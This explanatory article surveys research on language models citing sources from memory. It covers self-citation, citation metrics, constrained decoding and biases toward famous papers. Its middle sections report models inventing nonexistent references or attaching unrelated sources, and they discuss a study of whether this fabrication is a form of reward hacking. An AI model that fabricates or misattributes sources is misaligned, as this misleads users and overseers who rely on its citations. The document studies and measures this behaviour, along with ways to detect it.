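# Training language models to cite the pretraining documents behind their knowledge

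## What does it mean for a language model to cite its training data?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer many factual questions without looking anything up because it learned facts from the web pages, books and papers in its training data. If a user asks for a source, the model will usually give one, but without a search tool it generates the title from the same trained network as the answer. For several years, researchers have tried to make models reliably name the training document behind a statement from memory alone. They call this intrinsic or internal citation; a plainer name is self-citation.

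### How a model comes to hold facts

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. A neural network computes the probabilities using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

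Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The network works through a huge body of text, predicting each token from the ones before it, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the parameters so that the tokens that really came next become a little more probable. For a document made of tokens x₁ to x_T, training pushes up the sum

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁).

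A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. To predict well after the words "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is", it has to give a high probability to "Virginia Woolf". A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without a document in its context.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose first training stage used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The second stage has the form of continual pretraining, in which a pretrained model continues to predict tokens on a selected set of documents. Researchers who want to teach a model to cite tend to start with continual pretraining, since few can afford to repeat the first stage. The base training of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024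 processors.

Instruction tuning comes after pretraining and trains a model on example requests paired with good answers. It mostly teaches the model how to respond. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) use it to teach a model to give an answer and then a source. They assume that the facts and the sources are already in the weights.

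### Why ordinary training leaves no record of sources

That assumption fails for an ordinary model. The terms in the sum above concern only the document's tokens, not where the document came from. Training on each document slightly changes a vast number of parameters, and later documents change the same parameters again. The finished network has no separate record of what each document contributed. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on data origins, states that the parameters do not link back to the training data by default.

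Often the training text included no source label for the model to learn. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) calls conventional pretraining "context-free" because developers strip out a text's source, author and date while preparing it. Some identifiers survive by chance. A scientific paper, unlike a forum post, prints its own title on the first page, and other papers repeat that title in their reference lists.

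Restoring the labels only partly solves the problem, because their position also matters. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi placed each page's web address before its text and excluded the address from the training objective, so the model learned to predict the text from the address. To cite a source, a model must instead predict the address from the text. In a follow-up study, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) also tried placing labels after the text and training the model to predict them, which is the order citation requires. Both teams wanted faster training, and neither tested whether the model could cite.

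The leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check a model's citations against the corpus. Olmo 3 is an exception because all its training data is public, but publishing the data does not teach the model which documents its knowledge came from.

### Self-citation and external citation

Most citations that users see in chatbots today are external citations, which point to documents fetched by a search system rather than to the model's training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer that cites them. Other systems have the model draft an answer from memory first, then search for documents that match each claim.

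Like the products, most research has focused on citing outside documents. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found 126 approaches that use outside documents and 25 that rely on knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Most of the 25 only measure how existing models behave. There is a good practical reason to use outside documents, which is that search improves citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of citing and found that adding search made the largest difference. On a fact-checking dataset, it raised one method's citation score from 27% to 77%.

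An external citation cannot show where the model's own knowledge came from. If the search happens after the answer is written, the document it finds played no part in the writing. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls such citations unfaithful by design. Searching first is better but doesn't guarantee a faithful citation, since a model may answer from memory and then attach a passage that looks suitable.

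Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that a small open model sometimes cited a passage because it shared words with the answer. They had the model answer from five retrieved passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about the actor. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Between 9% and 15% of citations moved to the altered passage on the three datasets built from Wikipedia, compared with about 3% on a fourth built from web pages. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported rates of up to 57%, but they did not include the comparison run that Khan and Bhuyan added, in which no words were planted.

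Self-citation is closed-book: the model has neither search nor supplied documents. It must produce both the answer and a document identifier, a string that stands for one training document, such as a title, a web address or an invented code. A related technique, generative retrieval, also has a model produce identifiers from memory, but a second model then reads the answer from the identified document. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts that as external citation, which makes sense because the model that answers can read the document.

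### Three questions to ask of a citation

When a language model cites a source, we can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it caused the model's knowledge. Papers on citation often use "attribution" for all three without distinguishing them. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates the last two. A corroborative source supports the statement, and a contributive source is a training document that helped to produce it. Simpler names for these are "supporting source" and "causal source".

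An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose someone asks a model when the lighthouse at Marrick Point was first lit. The model answers 1874, a date it learned from a sailor's blog that dozens of websites had copied. Here are four sources it might name.

| Source the model names | Exists? | Supports "1874"? | Caused the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lamps of the Northern Coast*, a book nobody wrote | No | No | No |
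| A harbour board report about dredging | Yes | No | No |
| A printed county leaflet that gives the date but was never in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| The sailor's blog | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first is a fabricated source, an error common enough in ordinary models to need its own section. A reader with a library catalogue can find this out in a minute. Ruling out the dredging report takes longer because the reader has to open it. The leaflet passes every check a reader could make, but it played no part in producing the answer.

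A document can also help cause an answer without supporting it. Suppose instead that the blog said only that the light came two years after the wreck of the *Corrina*, and that a separate list of wrecks dated the wreck to 1872. If the model combined the two, both documents are causal sources, but neither alone states or entails the date. A document can also support a false answer. If the keeper's log shows that the lamp was first lit in 1876, a blog that says 1874 still supports the model's wrong answer.

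Whether a document supports a sentence doesn't depend on which model wrote the sentence. A document is usually said to cause a model's answer if the answer would have changed had the document been missing from training. This depends on the particular model and its training data, so it can't be determined by reading the document.

Which question matters depends on why someone wants the citation. For checking a fact, any real source that supports it will do, and the county leaflet is arguably better than the blog. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a generated legal document. A lawyer checking whether it complies with local law needs supporting sources, which can come from anywhere, while one checking which earlier documents it borrows from needs causal sources. Copyright claims and payments to authors also require causal sources, as does debugging, when a developer wants to find the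 pages from which a model learned something false.

Transparency is another motive, though it is less closely tied to citation. Huang and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but such a summary doesn't identify a source for each answer. They also argue that self-citation still works when search is unavailable and takes less compute. They estimate that a standard retrieval method gives the model about 130 times as much input per question.

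### Scoring citations

Nearly every experiment reports citation precision and citation recall. Citation precision is the share of the model's citations that are correct. Citation recall measures how much of what needed a citation received a good one, but its definition varies. For long answers, Huang and colleagues measure the share of claims that the cited documents fully support. Saxena and colleagues measure the share of a reference list's sources that the model named.

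Take an answer with four claims and five citations:

- The first claim has two citations, and both support it.
- The second has one, which supports it.
- The third has two: one names a book that does not exist, and the other a real article on a different subject.
- The fourth has none.

Three of the five citations are correct, so precision is 60%. Two of the four claims have support, so recall by claims is 50%. Suppose a grader also has a list of eight documents that the answer should cite, including the three it cites correctly. Recall by sources is then three out of eight, or 37.5%. The same answer gets a different recall figure under each definition, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers define recall the same way.

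When each question has a single correct document, researchers often use Hits@k instead. The model produces a ranked list of candidate identifiers, and the score is the share of questions for which the correct one is among the top k. If the correct document comes 1st, 3rd, 1st, 12th and 7th on five questions, Hits@1 is 40% and Hits@10 is 80%. Hits@1 is the relevant score for a user who sees only one citation. The score also depends on which questions are counted, and Khalifa and colleagues count only those that the model answered correctly. If the model had answered ten questions and got only these five right, a Hits@1 of 40% would mean that it gave both the right answer and the right source on two of the ten.

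These scores can measure whether a cited document caused the model to know a fact only if the experimenter already knows which document taught it. With real corpora, the answer key usually lists documents that support the fact, whether or not the model learned it from them.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can at least stop a model from fabricating sources, by allowing it to write only identifiers from a fixed list where a citation belongs. Suppose the only titles on the list are *Harbour Lights*, *Harbour Law* and *Marsh Birds*. The first word must then be "Harbour" or "Marsh". After writing "Harbour", the model might give "Master" a probability of 0.50, "Lights" 0.20 and "Law" 0.05, with the rest spread over other words. The software removes every option except "Lights" and "Law", because no other word continues a title on the list, and rescales their probabilities to 0.80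 and 0.20.

Khalifa and colleagues apply this to the identifiers in their training corpus. After the model finishes its answer, their software inserts a marker that opens a citation, then runs beam search, which tracks several of the most probable permitted identifiers at once. This search also produces the ranked list for Hits@k. Huang and colleagues restrict their models to the titles in their corpus in much the same way.

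The method guarantees only that the cited source exists. In the example, the model's first choice was a title not on the list, and the software turned it into a confident-looking reference to *Harbour Lights*. A model with no usable memory of the source will still name a real document, and a reader will find a real but wrong source harder to spot than an invented title. The restriction also complicates comparisons between models. Huang and colleagues could not impose it on GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model they tested alongside their own, so GPT-4.1 could invent titles when theirs could not.

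## How often do models invent the sources they name from memory, and why?

An ordinary chatbot is not restricted to a fixed list of titles, so it can cite works that do not exist. In tests published in 2026, models without search invented from about 10% to 98% of the references that researchers asked for. The rate depends on the model, the subject, the wording of the request, and how closely a reference must match a real work to count as real.

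### Rates without search

In the largest of these tests, *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. They searched for every title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and counted a reference as invalid if they found no title at least 90% similar. Half of the roughly 332,000 references were invalid, with rates ranging from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. These figures combine runs with and without search, but the range was almost the same without search, at 14.68% to 95.27%.

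The count is fairly reliable, because only 8 of the 400 invalid references the team checked by hand were acceptable. But a reference with a real title and made-up authors counted as valid. The prompt also required an exact number of references and ruled out an empty list, so a model that couldn't name enough real papers almost had to invent some.

The measured rate of invented references can depend as much on the matching rule as on the model. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models in four academic fields and scored each from 0 to 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record. With a pass mark of 80, the share counted as invented ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a pass mark of 65, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%. A separate model with web search checked 75 of the references that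 scored between the two marks and found that 71 were real works. The lower figures are therefore the better estimate of outright invention, because the higher ones include many garbled references to real papers.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to real writing. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. Any real paper counted, even if it didn't suit the passage. The models invented 55.4% of the references overall, from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined half the requests. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of the references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%.

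| Study | Task | Models | Invented references, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | List references in an area of computer science | 13 | 14.7% to 95.3% |
| Naser | List references in one of four fields | 10 | 9.3% to 23.8% (looser match); 11.4% to 56.8% (strict match) |
| Topaz and colleagues | Supply a reference missing from a biomedical passage | 26 | 10.2% to 98.4% |

Newer models invent fewer sources on average, but progress is uneven. According to Naser, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in 2023 and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Under Naser's own strict rule, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for its successor, GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The five models from 2026 that Topaz and colleagues tested invented 35.3% of their references. The newest of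 the five was released in May 2026, so the figure doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

Invention rates can be much lower for legal citations. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on citing sections of Thai law from memory, and the best almost never cited a section that did not exist. Laws are a small, closed set, and their sections are usually numbered in order, so a wrong guess at a section number will often match a real section. A low invention rate is therefore weaker evidence that a model remembers statutes than it would be for papers.

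### Rates with search

Models that can search the web invent fewer sources, but they still invent some. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems with search. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive has gaps, so a few of these pages may once have existed. The highest rate came from a "deep research" agent, a system that runs many searches to write a long report. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool for checking addresses, dead links fell to less than 1% of the addresses cited.

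A system can also have a search tool and not use it. With search available, the 13 proprietary models in *NitiBench+* invented almost no sections of law, while Qwen3-8B, which seldom or never called the tool, invented 19.2% of the sections it cited. A similar failure to use search may explain why the models tested by Xu and colleagues had a slightly higher average invalid rate with search on (54.8%) than with it off (52.7%). Xu and colleagues switched search on through an outside service and warn that this may not have activated the vendors' own search tools.

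Even when a model finds the right paper, it may get the details wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three search-equipped models the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference. The models got 83.6% of individual fields right, such as the year or the journal, but only 50.9% of references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models still rely on memory, though search engines may not have indexed the newest papers yet.

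### How a model assembles a false reference

A model writes a reference as it writes anything else, one token at a time. Its training data contains so many references that it learns the format well, including the surnames, year, title, journal, volume and pages. If it has seen a particular reference often, one continuation is far more probable than the others at each step, and the model reproduces the reference. When it has seen the reference only once or twice, many continuations are about equally probable, and the model picks one that suits the topic. Each choice then affects the next, so a title about marketing makes the name of a marketing journal likely to follow.

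In an example from Niimi (2026), *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 was asked for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It cited "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. This paper does not exist, but most parts of the citation are real. Chitturi and Raghunathan had written together about consumers' emotional responses to products, another paper's title begins with "RFM and CLV", and the journal that GPT-4.1 named exists.

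If this account is right, models should invent more sources where their training data is thinner, as they do. Xu and colleagues found 29% of references invalid in computational linguistics, a subject widely covered on the web, and 80% in digital libraries. In Naser's audit, all ten models invented more when asked for recent works than for foundational ones. In Xu and colleagues' data, 28% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year that most of the models' training data barely covered.

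### How often must a model see a reference to remember it?

Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some detail wrong, and 17 matched no paper. The failure rate is therefore 17% if a reference only has to point to a real paper, and 85% if every detail has to be correct.

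Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often a reference appeared in GPT-4.1's training data, so Niimi used the paper's citation count on Google Scholar as a proxy. For the references that matched a real paper, he converted the generated record and the true one into numerical vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means essentially identical. The best-fitting line was

similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations),

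so a paper with ten times as many citations scored about 0.2 higher. Citation counts accounted for 56% of the variation in similarity.

Niimi also reports two thresholds. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data, and its midpoint fell at ln(citations) = 4.51, or about 90 citations. He takes this as the point where the model starts to shift from making up records to recalling them. He puts almost perfect recall at about 1,200 citations, but this second threshold has a weaker basis. It comes from the least-cited paper in the cluster of near-perfect records, which had 1,248 citations. GPT-4.1 still made errors on papers well above that number. It gave the wrong year, venue and final author for the original paper on retrieval-augmented generation, which had 12,218 citations.

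Models recall titles and first authors more reliably than the other details of a reference. Among the 68 partly wrong records, the accuracy of titles and first authors began to improve at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning a paper's title and first author in many places, while the other details seldom appear outside reference lists.

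Larger studies support much of this order. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references from nine open models. When asked for 15 references at a time, the best model got 40% of titles right, but no model got more than about 13% of author lists right. In the biomedical test, Topaz and colleagues found that references with a working identifier had the correct journal 97.1% of the time but the correct author list only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically right and the model had invented the rest.

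Niimi's result for years is less convincing. He found no link between a paper's citation count and whether GPT-4.1 gave the right year, and suggests that the model guesses a year in which the topic was popular. But his prompt asked for recent papers and included a template with the year 2023 filled in. The four incorrect references he describes in detail are all dated 2023, so the model may have copied the template. He also excluded the 15 fully correct references from this part of the analysis. In the biomedical test, 95.8% of the references with a working identifier had the right year.

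Frequent exposure can also cause errors when two well-known works resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and both have thousands of citations. GPT-4.1 merged them into one citation with mostly the right authors but a false title, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives".

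The two thresholds are best treated as a rough description of one model. The sample was small and came from a single discipline, and citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in the training data. The counts also date from October 2025, more than a year after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff.

### Why doesn't the model say it doesn't know?

Patchy memory explains why a model gets a reference wrong, but not why it gives one at all. One common explanation is that training rewards guessing confidently over admitting ignorance. A reader or automated grader who doesn't look up the sources will tend to prefer an answer that cites some.

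In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea by comparing models before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining and begin with instruction tuning. Twelve versions of three open models answered 900 questions about research papers and court cases, a third of which had no correct citation. With a neutral prompt, 34.2% of the post-trained models' answers contained at least one invented source. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the figure rose to 73.7%. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, it rose to only about 45%, so length alone does not explain the increase.

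For the models that had only been pretrained, the figure instead fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. These models hardly ever cited anything, so the drop doesn't show that they were cautious. A fourth pretrained model, which Naboulsi added later, behaved like the post-trained ones.

These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but a simpler explanation is that the models may just have learned to do what users ask, since most of the rise in invented sources had already appeared after instruction tuning. Part of the rise also comes from models citing more works when asked to, which gives them more chances to invent one. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changed the reward during training could show whether the reward is the cause.

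Whether models give citations depends heavily on the prompt. Naser also asked the models 3,030 questions without requesting references, and no answer contained a formal citation. When Naboulsi used a prompt stating that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

### Can a model detect its own inventions?

Asking a model whether a reference is real works badly. Xu and colleagues showed 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers and asked which were real. Even with the search setting on, the models averaged 38% correct, below the 50% expected from guessing.

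In 2023 Agrawal and colleagues proposed an indirect test of whether a cited paper exists, which is to ask the model several times, in separate conversations, who wrote it. The answers should agree if the model has memorized a real paper, and differ if it made the paper up, because it then has to make up the authors afresh each time. But models often invent co-authors for real papers too, so disagreement over the full list is poor evidence that a paper doesn't exist. The first author is probably a better guide.

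Another approach is to repeat the original request and see which references come back. In Naser's audit, 29% of the references that a model gave in only one of three runs were real, compared with 89% of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between different models worked even better, since 96% of the references that three or more models gave were real. Xu and colleagues similarly found that about half of GPT-5's valid references repeated one it had already given, compared with 4% of its invalid ones. However, filtering by repetition also discards real but obscure works that a model recalls only occasionally.

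Researchers with access to a model's weights can instead record its internal activity as it processes a reference and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell real references from invented ones. A probe's success is often measured by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random invented reference as more suspect than a random real one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, Naboulsi's probe scored 0.886 on references from questions that were not in its training data.

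Such probes generalize poorly, however. When Naboulsi trained one on general true and false statements, it scored 0.434 on references, no better than chance. Working with a larger model, Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each part of a reference and got scores between 0.81 and 0.92, but a probe trained on one part, such as titles, was close to useless on another, such as authors. There seems to be no general signal of fabrication, so each kind of error needs its own labelled examples.

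Probes may be unnecessary if a simpler measure works as well. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models on general facts rather than references and found that the probabilities the models gave to their own words flagged errors better than probes did in all but the smallest models. Pushing the models' internal activity in the "truthful" direction did not produce correct answers in any of them. Chen and colleagues had more success with references, improving accuracy by suppressing a small set of neurons linked to errors. To check only whether a work exists, though, a database search is easier than any of these methods.

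### Invented references in published papers

Many authors evidently skip that search. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security and found that 604 of them, or 1.1%, contained a reference that was untraceable or had seriously wrong details. The share averaged 0.9% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.6% in 2025. Some of these errors predate chatbots, so people must have made them without one. In medicine, an earlier audit by Topaz and colleagues flagged thousands of references as suspected inventions, including 18 of the 30 in one paper on urinary surgery.

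## Which sources do models remember, and which do they overlook?

When a model names a real source from memory, it usually names a well-known one. The real papers that models cite tend to have many more citations than the papers researchers cite. This extends the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for how recognition tends to go to those who already have it. Models also cite prestigious journals and open-access papers disproportionately, and weaker evidence suggests the same of left-leaning news outlets. It is harder to tell whether models prefer famous works or can't recall the others.

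### The gap in citation counts

Andres Algaba and colleagues published an early test in 2024, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*. They hid the citations in 166 papers from machine-learning conferences and asked models to supply the missing references without search. The papers had come out after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have copied their reference lists. Its suggestions resembled the papers' actual references in many ways but were more highly cited. The difference remained after they controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue.

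The group then ran a much larger test across 19 fields, reported in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers and asked for as many relevant references as the paper really had, again without search. GPT-4o produced 274,497 references, of which 116,939 (43%) matched a record in a large bibliographic database. The true share is probably a little higher, because the team checked 58 unmatched references by hand and found that 5 were real. References were more likely to exist in the humanities and social sciences, partly because those fields cite older work than the natural sciences do.

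In every field, the real references GPT-4o named had a higher median citation count than the papers' own references. About 90% were among the most cited 10% of works in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

Naser's audit of ten models, also without search, suggests that they favor well-cited papers too. The median citation count of the references he confirmed as real ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, while the medians for the four fields lie between 50 and 100. This evidence of bias is weaker because his prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and a person following those instructions would also name well-cited papers.

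### Preference or memory?

Famous papers could dominate these results even if a model cited famous and obscure papers equally often. Suppose it generates references to five famous papers and five obscure ones, but garbles four of the obscure ones beyond recognition. Researchers who count only references that match a real record will find six, five of them famous. This bias is plausible because models reproduce references more accurately when the cited papers have more citations.

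Algaba and colleagues tried to rule this out. When GPT-4o named six real references for a paper, for example, they compared those six with the six most cited works in the paper's own reference list. If GPT-4o were only recalling the most famous works in that list, the two sets should have had similar citation counts. But GPT-4o's references were significantly more cited in 14 of the 19 fields. The exceptions were history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine. A small sample may explain the result in philosophy, which had only 15 papers, but not in medicine, which was one of the largest fields in the study.

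But this control is inconclusive, because GPT-4o mostly didn't reproduce the human lists. Only 8.78% of the real references it named appeared in the paper's own list. It was drawing on the whole literature, which contains many works more famous than anything a typical paper cites, so a model that could recall only famous works would pass the same test.

Two other experiments come closer to separating memory from choice. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested memory alone by asking 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. Models tended to score higher on papers with more citations, but the correlation was only 0.15 (1 would be perfect). The sample may understate the link, since half the papers had 24 citations or fewer. The printed template for the title questions also contains the answer,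 so models would need little memory of the papers to answer them.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose which papers to cite, separately from how well they recall them. The models had no search, and they didn't need to recall papers because the prompt supplied the candidates. The team collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a method for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each prompt showed a random 30 of them, with real titles and abstracts but invented authors, shuffled years and no citation counts. The model then wrote a short review or position piece citing at most ten.

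All eleven models cited some papers more often than random choice would explain. If the choices had been random, the twelve most-cited of the 120 papers would have received 15.6% of citations. They received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 prompts. Eight human experts who worked through 53 of the same prompts showed no comparable preference, but one of them did 41 of the 53.

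The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work. They may have done so because they recognized the abstracts and remembered which papers people cite. To test this, the team had models rewrite every title and abstract. GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed, so they didn't depend on memorized wording, though it could still have recognized papers by their ideas.

Models therefore narrow the literature even when they don't need to recall papers from memory. But the experiment doesn't show that they favour the most famous papers, because it included only papers with 50 to 500 citations. Both memory and choice probably contribute to the gap that Algaba and colleagues found, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

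### Age, journal and access

Algaba and colleagues report that GPT-4o favored recent work only in the references it invented. Its real references had the same median publication year as the human references, but included fewer works from before 2000, more from 2000 to 2012, and fewer from the most recent years. A preference for new papers can't explain why its real references had higher citation counts than the human ones, and the difference persisted among works published in the same year.

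The real references also had shorter titles and fewer authors, typically one to three, compared with two to six in the human lists. A likely cause is that long titles and author lists are harder to memorize and reproduce without a mistake.

GPT-4o's choice of journals leans more clearly towards prestige. *Nature* and *Science* ranked high in both the human and the generated lists. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* made the top ten only among GPT-4o's real references. *Applied Physics Letters* and *PLOS ONE*, which publishes sound papers regardless of their expected importance, made it only among the human references.

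Models also cite free-to-read papers disproportionately often. In Naser's audit, the open-access share of confirmed references ran from 77.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.8% for GPT-5-mini, compared with roughly 50% to 55% of published literature. The obvious explanation is that developers can collect free papers more easily for training. Famous papers may also be more likely to have a free copy, in which case the citation gap explains part of the difference. Free access doesn't guarantee that a model will name a paper, since *PLOS ONE* is itself an open-access journal.

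### What models cite when a paper disagrees

Researchers cite different kinds of work for different purposes, and the bias varies with the purpose. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers presented at language-technology conferences in 2025. They gave six models the surrounding text, without access to search, and asked them to write each missing sentence and name real papers for it. Another model then labelled each human-written or generated sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

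The papers that the models named had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those that humans cited for the same purpose. The exception was contrasting citations, where the gap was much smaller and some models named less-cited papers than humans did. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratio was as low as 0.78.

Age was the bigger problem for contrasting citations. Human authors tend to argue with recent, less famous papers, while the models named works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones humans chose. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a model can't have learned about a paper published after its training. But Liu and colleagues still found the pattern among works published before any of the models were trained.

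In one example, the human authors had cited a 2024 paper by Riemer and colleagues to say that language models fail to achieve a useful form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a 2023 paper by Kosinski, "Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models", and wrote that models can show such abilities. The replacement is a real paper on the right topic, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

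The models also rarely cited a paper's own authors or their direct co-authors. They did so in at most 1.6% of the cases that Liu and colleagues could trace, compared with 7% to 10% for humans. Algaba and colleagues also found fewer self-citations in GPT-4o's lists. This may be an improvement if the models instead cite work that an author would otherwise miss, but a researcher's earlier papers are often the right ones to cite.

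Liu and colleagues repeated part of the test with GPT-5.1's web search turned on. Its citations were just as uncritical in tone, but the team doesn't report whether search reduced the bias towards highly cited papers.

### Do different models overlook the same works?

Several results suggest that models share the same bias, so asking a second model may do little to correct the first. In the experiment with supplied candidates, the preferences of any two models had an average correlation of at least 0.65. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. When Alemohammad and colleagues combined the choices of all eleven models with equal weight, 72% of the excess concentration remained.

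Agreement looks lower when models must produce the titles themselves. In Naser's audit, most pairs of models shared only 15% to 25% of their combined titles. But those titles include invented ones, which rarely match, so the figure is weak evidence of which real works the models share.

Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, looked for patterns common to references that models produce from memory. They reused the 10,000 papers and GPT-4o lists from the larger Algaba study, keeping only real references, and collected new lists from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained classifiers to distinguish generated lists from human ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

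Using only the citation links between papers, a classifier could tell GPT-4o's reference lists from human ones with 61% accuracy. The same method could tell human lists from random papers in the same field with about 90% accuracy. GPT-4o's references are therefore linked to one another much as human ones are, and it was not simply listing famous papers at random. Accuracy in telling GPT-4o's lists from human ones rose to 83% when the classifier instead used numerical representations of the titles' meaning, and to about 93% with neural networks that combined meaning and links.

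A classifier trained on GPT-4o's lists also identified Claude's about 72% of the time, so the two models' lists share some of the features the classifier relied on. Mobini and colleagues didn't establish what those features are. They could include a preference for certain topics or methods, or something as simple as shorter titles.

### News outlets and websites

There is much less evidence about sources outside academic literature. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked three models to support or refute 12 statements about American politics, 160 times each. The researchers do not describe giving the models a search tool. Their prompt asked for headlines and listed ten news outlets, of which they classed four as left-leaning, three as centrist and three as right-leaning.

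GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku cited *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN most, and rarely named the *Washington Examiner*, the *New York Post* or Fox News. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear preference, because 99.4% of its final answers named none of the ten listed outlets. Models also named organizations outside the list, such as the Pew Research Center, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Reuters.

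These preferences are for outlet names, not particular articles. For 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 complete citations, the researchers could find no similar headline, and Claude did no better. The result also doesn't prove a political preference, because the three favourites are large outlets that other websites quote constantly, so the models may just have seen their names more often.

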